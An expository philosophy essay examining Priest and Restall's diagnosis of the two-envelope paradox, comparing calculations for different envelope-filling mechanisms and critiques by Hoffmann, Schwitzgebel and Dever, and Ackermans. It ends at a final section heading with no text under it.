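# Priest and Restall on the Two-Envelope Paradox: Why Ignorance Should Leave You Indifferent

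## What is the switching argument, and why must something be wrong with it?

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you do not know what your choices will bring. You hold a sealed envelope of money and may swap it for a second one, knowing only that one of the pair holds double what the other does. A short calculation seems to show that the other envelope is worth a quarter more than yours on average, although you know nothing that sets the two apart. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have offered many explanations of the error, but none is generally accepted. In *Envelopes and Indifference*, the logicians Priest and Restall (2008) trace the error to a missing fact, which is how the money got into the envelopes.

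### The choice on offer

You know that one of two sealed envelopes contains exactly twice as much money as the other. You don't know either amount, which envelope has more, or how the amounts were chosen and assigned to the envelopes. You pick whichever envelope you like, A, and leave the other, B. Before you open A, you are offered the chance to swap it for B. This is the closed version of the puzzle. In the opened version, you see what is in A before you decide.

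You also want as much money as possible on average, and you care about nothing else. Without this assumption, you could refuse to switch because you dislike risk, or because you are rich and might not care about a few more dollars, but neither reason would reveal a mistake in the calculation. In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) gets the same effect by supposing that x dollars are worth exactly x units of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the chooser.

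Published statements of the puzzle differ in whether they mention shuffling the envelopes. In Ackermans's version, someone shuffles them before labelling them A and B. The philosopher Terry Horgan has you choose one of the two and doesn't mention shuffling or who filled them. A fair shuffle gives A an even chance of holding more money, whatever happened beforehand. Without one, you don't know the chance that the envelope you pick holds more, so you need some other reason to put the probability at one half.

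### Expected value, indifference and priors

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 1/2 · $10 + 1/2 · $0 = $5. You would average $5 per toss over a long run, though no single toss pays that amount. In an example from Ackermans, you know that one envelope contains $50 and the other $100, and you think A is equally likely to be either one. The expected value of A is then 1/2 · $50 + 1/2 · $100 = $75, although neither envelope contains $75.

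For a fair coin, you know the chances. When you don't know them, you can use a traditional rule called the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. For example, if a ball in a bag is either red or black and you have no idea how anyone picked it, the rule gives each colour a probability of 1/2.

The rule is convenient but has critics, including the philosopher Brian Weatherson. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), he says that adopting such a principle normally means confusing risk with uncertainty. You know the chances under risk, as with the coin, but not under uncertainty, as with the ball. He adds that indifference principles tend to produce incoherent views in certain paradoxical situations. The two-envelope puzzle is an obvious place to look for such incoherence, because one of its steps can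 rest on the principle.

A prior is the probability distribution you assign to the possible amounts before opening any envelope. For example, you might think the smaller amount is $1, $2 or $4, each with probability 1/3. The puzzle doesn't specify a prior, and the argument for switching doesn't explicitly use one.

### The argument for switching

The argument runs as follows.

1. Let x be the amount in envelope A.
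2. If A has the smaller amount, B contains 2x. If A has the larger amount, B contains x/2.
3. You have no reason to think that A is more likely to have the smaller amount than the larger, or the other way round. Each possibility therefore has a probability of 1/2.
4. The expected value of switching is 1/2 · 2x + 1/2 · x/2 = x + x/4 = 5x/4.
5. The expected value of keeping is x.
6. Since 5x/4 is greater than x, you should switch.

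Suppose that A contains $20. Then B contains either $40 or $10, so switching either gains you $20 or loses you $10. If these outcomes are equally likely, switching gets you $25 on average, compared with the $20 you would have by keeping A. The same reasoning applies to any amount x in A, because the possible gain is always twice the possible loss. So it seems that you can know you should switch without looking inside A.

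The arithmetic in the fourth step is also sound in other settings. De Canson (2017), in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, imagines someone who has 2 and can stake it on a fair coin, ending with 4 on heads and 1 on tails. Anyone who wants more money on average should accept. So the flaw in the switching argument cannot be a general mistake about averaging a doubling and a halving.

### Why the conclusion cannot stand

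The simplest objection is that you cannot tell the envelopes apart. Your evidence about A is the same as your evidence about B, so it gives you no reason to prefer B. Ackermans states this symmetry as a condition on probabilities: for any two amounts n and m, the chance that A contains n and B contains m equals the chance that A contains m and B contains n. It follows that A and B have the same expected value, so B's cannot be 25 per cent higher. A second person who holds B and knows only what you know could also follow the same six steps and conclude that A is worth 5/4 of B. You would then both be keen to trade, though whatever one of you gains the other must lose.

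Now suppose you switch. You hold B, still sealed, and someone offers you the chance to switch again. Let z be the amount in B. Envelope A contains either 2z or z/2, and you have no reason to favour either possibility, so the expected value of going back to A is 5z/4. By the same reasoning, you should switch back to A, then to B again, and so on without end. If each swap cost a cent, you would keep paying for ever while learning nothing and still holding one of the same two envelopes.

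Even before you switch, the same reasoning also supports keeping A if you start the calculation from B. Let y be the amount in B. Then A contains 2y or y/2, each with a probability of 1/2. Keeping A has an expected value of 5y/4, while switching gets you y, so by this reasoning you should keep A. De Canson lists three standard grounds for calling the conclusion that you should switch absurd: this mirror-image argument, the likeness of the envelopes, and the endless swapping. Horgan gives the same three.

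The original argument and its mirror image cannot both be right, at least so long as the averages are finite. If B is worth 5/4 of A whatever A contains, then the expected value of B is 5/4 of the expected value of A. If A is worth 5/4 of B whatever B contains, the expected value of A is 5/4 of the expected value of B. Put the two together and the expected value of A is 25/16 of itself, which is true of no positive finite number. (Some priors do give infinite expected values, and those cases need separate treatment.)

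The envelopes that contain $50 and $100 confirm the suspicion, because in this case at least, the steps lead from true beliefs to a false conclusion. All six steps can be repeated word for word: A contains some amount x, B contains 2x or x/2, and each possibility has a probability of 1/2. The conclusion would again be that switching is worth a quarter more than keeping. But here you can work out the averages directly, and both are $75. Half the time you gain $50 by switching, and half the time you lose $50.

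The swapping back and forth and the mirror-image argument discredit the reasoning by showing that it proves too much, but they don't show which envelope to choose. Only the similarity between the envelopes suggests an answer, which is that neither is preferable, and this assumes that your evidence about them is alike. De Canson notes that the assumption fails if you know that someone put money into A first and then tossed a coin to decide whether B would get double or half. In that case you should switch, and the argument for switching is no longer absurd.

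### Finding the fault and justifying a choice

A person can be sure that an argument is bad, and even sure what the right answer is, without being able to say which step is faulty. Martin Gardner, the American writer on recreational mathematics, discussed a related game in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982). Two people compare wallets, and whoever has less money takes the contents of the other's wallet. Each can reason that the game favours them, since they stand to win more than they stand to lose. Gardner could show that the game is fair, but admitted that he could not find the error in the players' reasoning.

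Much of the literature on the envelopes tries to find the faulty step. For Horgan this is the whole problem, since it is obvious to him that the choice is a toss-up. Ackermans thinks a diagnosis should also explain why this argument fails while others that look just like it, such as the coin bet, succeed. That has turned out to be hard, partly because the six steps are loose enough to have several readings. Ackermans reports that Horgan distinguished five readings in 2000 and diagnosed each separately, and that the statistician Richard Gill doubted in 2021 whether there is a formally correct argument to diagnose. Langtry (2004), in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox*, built a version of the paradox without probabilities, looked for the error there, and then applied what he found to the usual version.

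Finding the flaw in an argument for switching removes a reason to switch, but it doesn't give you a reason to keep your envelope or to regard the two envelopes as equally good. You might be indifferent, which means judging the options equally good, or you might have no ranking, which means having no verdict on how they compare. Either way, you lack a reason to switch. Indifference in this sense is an attitude to options, whereas the principle of indifference is a rule about probabilities. David Chalmers found a similar gap in his own analysis, written up in 1994. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, he explains that he never published it, partly because he came to think that it resolved the "numerical" paradox but not the "decision-theoretic" one.

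The question "ought you to switch?" has more than one meaning. Restall (2003), in *Thoughts*, a blog post written while his paper with Priest was still in manuscript, distinguishes two. You might be asking which action has the higher expected value given the process that actually put the money in the envelopes, or given what you know about that process. The answers can differ because the process may favour B without your knowing it. Restall added that he could not yet confirm this as their joint view, since he and Priest had not met to discuss it. The distinction is still useful for reading their paper, where what matters is your ignorance of the process as well as the amounts.

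### Where the puzzle and the paper came from

Gardner's wallet puzzle comes from a necktie puzzle by the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik. Two men dispute which of them has the finer tie, and agree that the owner of the better one will give it to the other as consolation. Each thinks he is equally likely to lose the tie he is wearing or win a better one, so each thinks the bargain favours him. The puzzle appears in Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations*, which W. W. Norton first published in 1942. According to the Mathematical Association of America, the book grew out of a French book of 1930.

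The two-envelope paradox became popular in the late 1980s. In spring 1988, the economist Barry Nalebuff set an envelope puzzle for readers of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He called the response "overwhelming" in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* and gave a whole column to the proposed solutions. Chalmers heard of the paradox from Douglas Hofstadter the same year. Philosophers began publishing on it in the 1990s, and Ackermans credits Anna Mahtani with reviving the debate in 2024.

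Priest and Restall's manuscript was in circulation by February 2003, and Restall owed Weatherson a reply to some comments. Priest had presented it at the Australian National University under a subtitle describing it as the definitive solution to the paradox. Restall protested on his blog that the subtitle was not his idea. The paper came out five years later, almost unchanged, on pages 283–290 of *Dialogues, Logics and Other Strange Things*, a volume of essays in honour of Shahid Rahman, so some writers cite it under 2003 and others under 2008.

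Priest and Restall hold that the switching argument is correct if the money was put into the envelopes in one way, and incorrect if it was put in in certain other ways. They conclude that someone who does not know which way was used should be indifferent between keeping and switching.

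## Where do Priest and Restall say the switching argument goes wrong?

The switching argument begins by letting x be the amount in A, but x could equally be the smaller amount or the amount in B. Priest and Restall set out all three calculations, which they call Form 1, Form 2 and Form 3, and which give different answers about whether to switch. They hold that each is correct for a different way of putting the money into the envelopes. Hoffmann (2022), in *Rationality applied*, reproduces the calculations and quotes key passages of their paper.

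### Three calculations

Form 1 starts with the smaller amount, n. One envelope contains n and the other 2n, and A could be either one.

| Form 1 | A has less | A has more | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | n | 2n | 3n/2 |
| Switching | 2n | n | 3n/2 |

Both options are worth the same, so you should be indifferent.

Form 2 is the switching argument, with x in A.

| Form 2 | A has less | A has more | Expected value |
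|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | x | x | x |
| Switching | 2x | x/2 | 5x/4 |

Form 3 is its mirror image, with y in B.

| Form 3 | A has less | A has more | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | y/2 | 2y | 5y/4 |
| Switching | y | y | y |

The principle of indifference gives the two cases a probability of 1/2 each in every table. Priest and Restall say in their one-sentence summary of the paper that this principle plays a role in prompting the conflicting values. The puzzle tells you only that one envelope contains twice as much as the other, which fits all three tables equally well.

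### Three ways to fill the envelopes

Priest and Restall use the word "mechanism" for a process by which the money gets into the envelopes. They describe one for each form.

- Mechanism 1: someone chooses a number n, tosses a fair coin to decide which envelope gets n, and puts 2n in the other.
- Mechanism 2: someone chooses a number x and puts it in A, then tosses a fair coin and puts either 2x or x/2 in B.
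- Mechanism 3: someone chooses a number y and puts it in B, then tosses a fair coin and puts either 2y or y/2 in A.

Whoever fills the envelopes can choose the starting number "in any way one likes", but it matters how the coin is used. Under Mechanism 2, the two cases in the Form 2 table are the two results of the toss. The same is true of Form 1 under Mechanism 1 and Form 3 under Mechanism 3. If you know the mechanism, you don't need the principle of indifference to assign each case a probability of 1/2, because you know that the coin is fair.

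Anyone can test these verdicts over a series of rounds. With Mechanism 2, Priest and Restall say, always switching earns 5/4 of what keeping earns in the long run, and choosing at random earns 9/8, halfway between the two. The starting amount can vary between rounds. Suppose A contains $10 in two rounds and $100 in two others, and the coin lands once each way for each amount. Keeping earns $220, while switching earns $20 + $5 + $200 + $50 = $275, or 5/4 as much. In four rounds of Mechanism 1, with n at $10 twice and $100 twice and the coin again landing once each way for each amount, keeping and switching would each earn $330.

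Form 2 doesn't justify swapping forever under Mechanism 2 either. Hoffmann points out that after the swap, A still contains x and B is still worth 5x/4 on average, so you should keep B.

### The wrong form for the mechanism

Priest and Restall, as quoted by Hoffmann, say the paradox comes from "giving reasoning of Form 2 in a context where Mechanism 1 is deployed".

Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20, and a coin decided which is which. If A contains $10, then x is 10 and B contains 2x, which is $20. If A contains $20, then x is 20 and B contains x/2, which is $10. So B is worth 1/2 · $20 + 1/2 · $10 = $15 on average, and so is A. B is equally likely to contain double or half of what is in A, but the doubling starts from $10 and the halving starts from $20, so you stand to gain $10 or lose $10. Form 2 averages 2x and x/2 as if x were the same number in both. Neither value of x gives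 the correct average of $15, since Form 2 makes B worth $12.50 when x is 10 and $25 when x is 20.

Under Mechanism 2, x is the same number however the coin lands. If someone put $10 in A before tossing the coin, B contains $20 or $5, and $12.50 is the correct average.

The mix-up isn't hard to find in print. Hoffmann cites a 1998 paper by John Norton, who describes someone putting a random amount in one envelope and twice as much in another, then shuffling them and handing them to two players. This setup matches Mechanism 1, but Norton's first player lets x be the amount in his own envelope and reasons by Form 2.

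If you know that the envelopes were filled by Mechanism 1, Priest and Restall's diagnosis shows both what is wrong with the switching argument and what you should do. But if you don't know the mechanism, it shows only that you aren't justified in relying on Form 2, and they need a further argument to conclude that you should be indifferent.

### Ali and Baba

Nalebuff's 1989 column shows how two people can face different mechanisms in the same game. In it, you give Ali an envelope of money. You toss a coin to decide whether to put twice or half as much in a second envelope, which you give to Baba. Each may look inside their own envelope, and they may trade if both agree. Ali finds $10 and reasons that Baba has $5 or $20, so trading would gain her $2.50 on average. Baba reasons the same way about whatever he finds, and also expects to gain 25 per cent. They cannot both be right, because the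 total doesn't change when they trade.

While both envelopes are still sealed, Ali is right to use Form 2, because her envelope was filled first and the coin determined what went into the other one (Mechanism 2). Baba should use Form 3 and keep his envelope, because the coin determined what went into his own (Mechanism 3). If Ali has $10, Baba has $20 if the coin doubled the money and $5 if it halved it, which is $12.50 on average. Trading would therefore gain Ali $2.50 on average and lose Baba the same amount. Baba's mistake is to treat his own amount as fixed, when it is Ali's envelope that contains $10 either way, as half of his $20 or twice his $5.

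Nalebuff's game has two features that the mechanisms lack. First, the players look at their money, so what Baba should then think depends on the prior probabilities of the amounts. Second, both players must agree to a trade. Nalebuff points out that Ali's 25 per cent gain depends on Baba always being willing to trade. If Baba agreed only when he had the smaller sum, Ali would lose money on every trade. Priest and Restall's chooser doesn't face this problem, because the swap needs nobody else's agreement.

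Nalebuff contrasts the story with what he calls the "original" version. That version has no coin toss, and the envelopes are mixed before the players get them. Ali and Baba are then in the same position, and neither has a reason to trade before looking.

### What the letter x has to do

Other writers also place the mistake where the argument introduces x. De Canson thinks it happens at the words "let x be the amount" in your envelope. Until then, you compare the two envelopes on equal terms, and any amount that could be in one could also be in the other. Afterwards, you look at B from the standpoint of A, as if you knew more than you do.

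She illustrates this with amounts of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If every amount in A must have both a double and a half in B, A can contain only 2 or 4. With the four cases equally likely, keeping is worth 3 on average and switching 3.75, which gives the familiar ratio of 5/4. But this leaves out the cases where A contains 1 and B 2, and where A contains 8 and B 4. If all six cases are included and equally likely, both options are worth 3.5 on average.

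De Canson's condition that the same amounts be possible in both envelopes does not by itself make the options equal. Suppose A and B respectively contain 1 and 2 with a probability of 10 per cent, 4 and 2 with 10 per cent, 2 and 4 with 40 per cent, and 2 and 1 with 40 per cent. Either envelope could contain 1, 2 or 4, and each has an even chance of containing more, yet A is worth 2.1 on average and B 2.4. Her examples avoid the problem because every case in them is equally likely. Mechanism 1 avoids it because the coin makes both ways of assigning each pair of amounts to the envelopes equally likely.

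De Canson also denies that the order of events matters in itself. It makes no difference to you whether someone tosses the coin before or after you enter the room. This seems right, and it suggests a better account of the mechanisms, on which filling A first matters because it makes the result of the toss independent of the amount in A.

Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, turn a similar idea into a general test for when you may use a letter for an unknown amount in an expected-value calculation without working through every amount it might be. Their main condition is that the letter must have the same conditional expectation in every case, meaning that its average is the same whichever case you suppose to be true. They also require the payoff in each case to be a linear function of the letter, such as 2x or x + 2 but not x squared. All three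 forms satisfy this second condition.

To apply the main condition to Form 2, write E(x | A has less) for the average amount in A when A is the smaller, and E(x | A has more) for the average when it is the larger. The expected value of B is then

1/2 · 2 · E(x | A has less) + 1/2 · 1/2 · E(x | A has more).

Under Mechanism 2, the coin doesn't affect the amount in A, so the average in A is the same whether A has more or less. The sum is then 5/4 of the average amount in A, and Form 2 passes. Under Mechanism 1, the average in A is twice as high when A has more as when it has less. If the average smaller amount is m, the sum is 1/2 · 2 · m + 1/2 · 1/2 · 2m = 3m/2, which is also the average amount in A, so Form 2 fails and the extra quarter disappears. Form 1 passes under Mechanism 1 because, as Gill (2021) observes, the smaller amount is independent of which envelope contains it.

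The table below gives the value of each letter when the starting number is $10, first if A has less and then if A has more.

| | n (Form 1) | x (Form 2) | y (Form 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 | $10, $10 | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |
| Mechanism 2 | $10, $5 | $10, $10 | $20, $5 |
| Mechanism 3 | $5, $10 | $5, $20 | $10, $10 |

Under each mechanism, only the letter in the matching form keeps its value.

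The same mistake is easier to see in two wagers from Schwitzgebel and Dever's later paper, *The Two Envelope Paradox and Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (2008). An envelope contains $1, $2, $10 or $20, each equally likely. The first wager pays double the contents if the envelope holds $1 or $2, and just the contents otherwise. The second pays double only if it holds $10 or $20. If you let X be the amount in the envelope, each wager seems to offer an even chance of X or 2X, so you would be indifferent between them. But their expected values are $9 and $15.75, because doubling $10 or $20 adds much more than doubling $1 or $2.

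Schwitzgebel and Dever say that Priest and Restall place a similar constraint on letters but make it too strong, because they require a letter to have the same actual value in each case when the same average would be enough. Their counterexample is a game in which you toss a coin and then draw a card. On heads the cards are 0, 2 and 4, and you win half the number you draw. On tails they are 1 and 3, and you win the number plus 2. No number appears in both sets, but the average is 2 in each, so you can let X be the number on the card and value the game at 1/2 · X/2 + 1/2 · (X + 2) = 3X/4 + 1. Setting X to 2 gives $2.50, the same result as working through the cards one by one.

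Hoffmann reads Priest and Restall as holding that each form is correct only if the envelopes were filled by the matching mechanism. But suppose someone puts $10 in one envelope, tosses a coin to decide whether to put $20 or $5 in the other, and then shuffles them. This isn't Mechanism 1 with a fixed n, because the smaller amount is sometimes $10 and sometimes $5. Still, the smaller amount averages $7.50 whether A has less or more, so Form 1 passes Schwitzgebel and Dever's test and correctly values each envelope at 3/2 · $7.50 = $11.25. Restall himself concluded in a 2003 blog post that you should be indifferent in a case like this. The three mechanisms are best read as clear examples of when each form works, and the condition on averages explains why.

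### Ackermans's classification

Using Form 2 where Mechanism 1 applies can be any of several mistakes, depending on what x means. Ackermans separates them using formal probability theory and finds four versions of the argument. He assumes that the envelopes are symmetrical, so his classification covers only cases where Form 2 gives the wrong answer.

The naive argument equivocates by using x for both the actual number of dollars in A and the expected value of A. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, these differ, since A holds one of those amounts but its expected value is $15. The two could be equal for some other set of amounts, but by symmetry B's expected value would then also be x, not 5x/4.

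In the ratio argument, x is a unit of measurement that changes with the contents of A. A therefore always contains 1 unit, while B contains either 2 units or 1/2, which averages 1.25. Ackermans accepts this calculation. When the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the ratio of B to A does average 1.25, and so does the ratio of A to B. The fault is in the rule of choosing the envelope with the higher average ratio, since a unit is worth $10 when A holds $10 and $20 when A holds $20.

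Some units that vary are harmless. If you measure both envelopes as shares of the total, each contains 1/3 or 2/3 and averages 1/2, which correctly makes them equal. To distinguish harmless units from misleading ones, Anna Mahtani proposed in 2024 that the unit must have the same expected value in each column of the decision table. Ackermans objects that this test depends on how you draw the table, since any unit passes if there is only one column. A unit with an infinite average in every column would pass too. He therefore requires a way to divide the possibilities into cases so that each ratio is constant within a case and the unit has the same finite, non-zero average in every case. The average ratios are then the average amounts divided by a single number, so they rank the envelopes correctly. The amount in A fails this test after a shuffle, but would pass under Mechanism 2 provided that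 its average is finite and not zero.

The third version treats x as the fixed but unknown amount in A, so the only possibilities are that B contains 2x or x/2. Ackermans calls this an impoverished sample space, meaning that the list of possibilities leaves out some of your uncertainty. The omission matters here because the size of x affects how much you gain or lose. If A contains the lowest possible amount, say $1, switching gains you only $1. If it contains the highest, say $200, switching loses you $100. Such an omission can be harmless in other cases. For example, if you want to know whether the President of the European Commission is a woman, you may not need to consider who the President might be.

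Ackermans's fourth version requires amounts with no upper limit and infinite expected values. It depends on a special kind of prior, and the mechanisms alone don't resolve it.

### Smullyan's version without probabilities

The logician Raymond Smullyan removed probability from the puzzle altogether in 1992. He gave apparently sound arguments for two propositions that cannot both be true:

1. The amount you will gain by switching, if you gain, is greater than the amount you will lose, if you lose.
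2. The two amounts are the same.

For the first, let x be the amount in A. Switching either gains you x or loses you x/2. For the second, let d be the difference between the envelopes. Switching either gains or loses you d.

*The Two-envelope Paradox With No Probability* argues that nobody can solve this version by examining probability distributions or disputing principles about probability and rational choice. That would be a serious objection to a diagnosis that relied on the chances being 1/2, but Priest and Restall's idea still works because a mechanism also determines which amounts go together in the two cases. Under Mechanism 1, with $10 and $20 in the envelopes, you gain $10 or lose $10, so the second proposition is true. The argument for the first fails because x is 10 when you gain and 20 when you lose. Under Mechanism 2, with $10 in A, you gain $10 or lose $5, so the first proposition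 is true. The argument for the second fails because d is 10 when you gain and 5 when you lose. Under Mechanism 3, with $10 in B, you gain $5 if A contains $5 and lose $10 if it contains $20, so both propositions are false.

None of this depends on the coin being fair. A heavily biased coin would leave the gains and losses the same, though it could change which envelope you should choose. But you do need a second case to compare with the actual one. If A contains $10 and B contains $20, you will gain by switching, so Smullyan's phrase "the amount you will lose, if you lose" refers to a loss that won't happen. Under Mechanism 1, the alternative is $20 in A and $10 in B, while under Mechanism 2 it is $10 in A and $5 in B. If someone just decided to put $10 in A and $20 in B, without tossing a coin, the process provides no alternative, and the phrase doesn't refer to a definite amount until you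 specify one.

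## Does not knowing how the envelopes were filled justify indifference?

Priest and Restall still need a way to get from not knowing the mechanism to being indifferent.

### The argument from ignorance

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each mechanism has its own right answer. Under Mechanism 1 keeping and switching are equally good, under Mechanism 2 you should switch, and under Mechanism 3 you should keep.
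2. You don't know which mechanism put the money in the envelopes.
3. Nothing you know favours one mechanism over another.
4. So you should be indifferent between keeping and switching.

Priest and Restall hold that the right way to reason depends on how the envelopes were filled, which you know nothing about, and they conclude that arguments for preferring either option "get no grip". There are at least two ways to reach that conclusion. You might say that every argument for switching has an equally good counterpart for keeping, so neither should persuade you. Or you might assign a probability to each way the envelopes could have been filled and work out which option is better on average.

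Hoffmann reconstructs the argument in the second way. If there are k mechanisms, the principle of indifference gives each a probability of 1/k, which is 1/3 when there are three. He also has you adopt a mixed strategy, letting chance decide whether you keep, switch or pick randomly between the two, each with a probability of 1/3. He offers all this as his own reading. The passages he quotes from Priest and Restall about priors fit the first way better, since they answer any argument from one probability distribution by pointing to an equally good one that supports the opposite choice.

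If the options are equally good, you may simply keep A rather than use the mixed strategy of tossing a coin. If the starting number is $100, tossing a coin gets you $112.50 on average under either Mechanism 2 or Mechanism 3, while keeping A gets you $100 under one and $125 under the other. The coin therefore makes your prospects steadier, but you care only about the overall average, so that is no reason to prefer it.

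### Choosing between envelopes that are already full

Mechanism 2 makes sense if the envelope is yours before the coin toss, as Ali's is in Nalebuff's game. But in the usual puzzle, both envelopes are full when you choose, and whoever filled them may not have known which one you would take.

Suppose this person put $100 in the left envelope and then tossed a coin to decide whether to put $200 or $50 in the right one. If you pick at random, you are equally likely to hold either envelope. The left envelope is worth $100 and the right one is worth $125 on average, so keeping and switching are both worth $112.50 on average. Neither Mechanism 2 nor Mechanism 3 describes your position, even though someone filled one envelope first and doubled or halved the amount for the other.

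Part of the trouble is that the letter A is ambiguous. Hoffmann observes in a footnote that in the mechanisms, A seems to name one particular envelope, while in his own argument it has to mean "the envelope you picked". If you had picked the right-hand envelope instead of the left-hand one, A in the second sense would have been a different envelope.

Restall considered a case like this in his February 2003 reply to Weatherson. In Weatherson's example, you hold an envelope containing n dollars, and the process was equally likely to put half or twice as much in the other. Restall agrees that, given what you know, you should switch. But he adds that you should be indifferent if you don't know which of the two envelopes you have and know that you are equally likely to have either.

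His distinction between two senses of "ought" explains how both answers can seem right. Suppose you picked the left envelope, with $100 in it. Given the process that actually filled the envelopes, switching is worth $125 on average and keeping only $100, so in one sense you ought to switch. Given what you know, each option is worth $112.50, so in the other sense you have no reason to switch. The second sense is the one that matters, because you can act only on what you know.

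This is a good answer to the case it covers, in which you know that you are equally likely to hold either envelope. Someone who knows nothing about how the envelopes were filled or how one was chosen may not know that. Restall's reply therefore supports indifference after a random pick, but leaves open whether ignorance alone justifies it.

### Mechanism 4 and the endless list

Hoffmann also objects that Priest and Restall never say whether their three mechanisms are the only ones. He adds a fourth, in which someone tosses a coin to choose which envelope to fill first, puts z in it, then tosses again to decide whether to put 2z or z/2 in the other. The four possible outcomes of the two tosses are equally likely.

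| Mechanism 4 | A first, B double | A first, B half | B first, A double | B first, A half | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | z | z | 2z | z/2 | 9z/8 |
| Switching | 2z | z/2 | z | z | 9z/8 |

This amounts to tossing a coin to choose between Mechanism 2 and Mechanism 3, with the same starting number. It gives the same result as picking at random between envelopes that are already full, so each option is worth $112.50 when z is $100.

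As Hoffmann accepts, adding Mechanism 4 to the list doesn't change the conclusion, because one mechanism then favours switching, one favours keeping and two favour neither. He worries that on longer lists, the numbers for and against switching might differ. You can easily make such a list by splitting Mechanism 2 into a version with a coin and a version with a die, where an even number doubles the money and an odd number halves it. Mechanisms 1 and 3 stay the same, and each of the four entries gets a probability of 1/4. If the starting number averages $100 in every case, switching gains you $25 on average under two of the entries and loses you $25 under one. Overall, switching then gains you $6.25 on average, even though you have only described one mechanism in more detail and learned nothing about the envelopes.

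Hoffmann argues that the list of possible mechanisms has no end. Tossing a coin to choose between any two mechanisms is itself a third mechanism. Tossing a coin to choose between the second and the third gives a fourth, and so on. If there are infinitely many mechanisms, he says, giving them equal probabilities would mean giving each a probability of zero, which makes no sense.

His way of lengthening the list is not very damaging, because each new entry is only a lottery between old ones. However the extra coins land, the money goes in by one of the original methods, and you could just adjust your probabilities for those. But other additions are new, such as Mechanism 2 with a biased coin, and there are infinitely many possible biases. If the chance of doubling is below 1/3, B is worth less than A on average, so you should keep A even though A got its money first.

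An infinite list does rule out the 1/k in Hoffmann's reconstruction, at least if you can number the mechanisms one by one and you accept the standard rules of probability. Equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, and zeros would add up to 0. (The statistician Bruno de Finetti was willing to change the rules. As Weatherson recounts, he rejected countable additivity, the axiom that makes you add up such an infinite series, because it forbids an even spread over the whole numbers.)

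But the list doesn't rule out unequal probabilities. You could give the first mechanism 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1. You could even balance the two sides by giving Mechanisms 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each, the next opposing pair 1/8 each, and so on. So Hoffmann is wrong if he means that nobody can assign probabilities to infinitely many mechanisms. Still, ignorance gives you no reason to choose one of these assignments over another.

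He also objects to the word "mechanism" because it suggests that someone planned the setup. In his example, John's uncles each send John money for his birthday, and one sum happens to be twice the other. John faces the same choice as you, but no coin toss links the two amounts, so none of the four mechanisms fits his case.

### Why the amounts matter too

Even if there are only three mechanisms, each with a probability of 1/3, that is not enough to justify indifference. Let E(x) be the average amount that goes into A under Mechanism 2, and E(y) the average amount that goes into B under Mechanism 3. Assume for now that all the averages are finite.

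Under Mechanism 1, switching gains you nothing on average. Under Mechanism 2, B is worth 5/4 of A, so switching gains you E(x)/4. Under Mechanism 3, A is worth 5/4 of B, so switching loses you E(y)/4. The expected gain from switching is therefore

1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · E(x)/4 − 1/3 · E(y)/4 = (E(x) − E(y))/12.

Switching gains you $5 if x averages $120 and y averages $60, and loses you $5 if the averages are reversed. The gain is zero only when E(x) and E(y) are equal and finite. If both were infinite, the gain would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

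The two averages need not be equal, because whoever fills the envelopes can choose the starting number in any way. One mechanism that favors switching and one that favors keeping don't necessarily cancel out, since more money may be at stake under one than under the other. Counting the mechanisms on each side would not work with unequal probabilities either. If the mechanisms have probabilities p₂ and p₃, they cancel out only when p₂ · E(x) equals p₃ · E(y).

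You seem to have no reason to expect more money under Mechanism 2 than under Mechanism 3, and that would restore the balance. But this argument applies the principle of indifference a second time, to the amounts, whereas Hoffmann's reconstruction applies it only to the mechanisms.

### Hoffmann's mirror images

Hoffmann agrees that you should be indifferent, but thinks you can ignore the forms and mechanisms when deciding what to do. He argues that you took A for no particular reason and could just as well have taken B. If you had, you would have called that envelope A, and the values of keeping and switching would have been reversed. So for every situation you might be in, there is another in which the envelopes were filled in the same way but you hold the other one. He concludes that you should be equally confident of being in either situation, and therefore indifferent.

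For example, suppose someone put an amount averaging $120 in one envelope, then put either double or half that amount in the other, with equal probability. If you hold the first envelope, switching gains you $30 on average. If you hold the second, it loses you $30 on average. If you are equally likely to hold either envelope, the gain and the loss cancel.

Pairing each mechanism with its mirror image is a clear improvement on counting mechanisms. Both halves of a pair contain the same amounts, so E(x) and E(y) must be equal. You don't have to decide how likely each pair is, because a pair adds nothing to the expected gain whatever its probability. Describing a mechanism in more detail makes no difference either, because dividing Mechanism 2 into a coin version and a die version also divides its mirror image. The approach also fits John's birthday envelopes, since he might have picked up either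 one. The averages must still be finite, as in the calculation with three mechanisms.

Hoffmann says that nobody had yet given a sound argument for indifference. That overlooks Dietrich and List's *The Two-Envelope Paradox: An Axiomatic Approach* (2005), which offers a justification for being indifferent before you open an envelope, derived from explicitly stated principles. Hoffmann lists the paper in his references.

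How much his argument adds depends on how you came to hold A. Hoffmann's formal statement of the puzzle includes the condition that you selected an envelope at random. If this means that you had a fair chance of picking either one, whatever was inside, the answer follows without any mirror images. If the two amounts are s and t, you are equally likely to hold either, so each option is worth (s + t)/2. This is true for every pair of amounts, and so for every mechanism. A fair shuffle, like the one in Ackermans's version, has the same effect. In these cases, the random choice is enough to justify indifference, and your ignorance of the mechanism makes no difference.

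But when Hoffmann uses the condition, he says only that you chose for no particular reason, which is a weaker claim. A magician can steer you to a particular card while you feel that you are choosing freely, and someone could steer you in the same way to the envelope filled first. You would then be in the position that Mechanism 2 describes. You might still have picked the other envelope, but you would not have had an even chance of doing so.

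You also have no reason to think anyone steered you towards the envelope filled first rather than the other. The principle of indifference would therefore give each envelope a probability of 1/2 of being yours. So without a random pick, Hoffmann's own argument depends on that principle, as his reconstruction of Priest and Restall does, though he applies it to the two halves of each pair and not to a list of mechanisms.

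### Can ignorance supply a probability?

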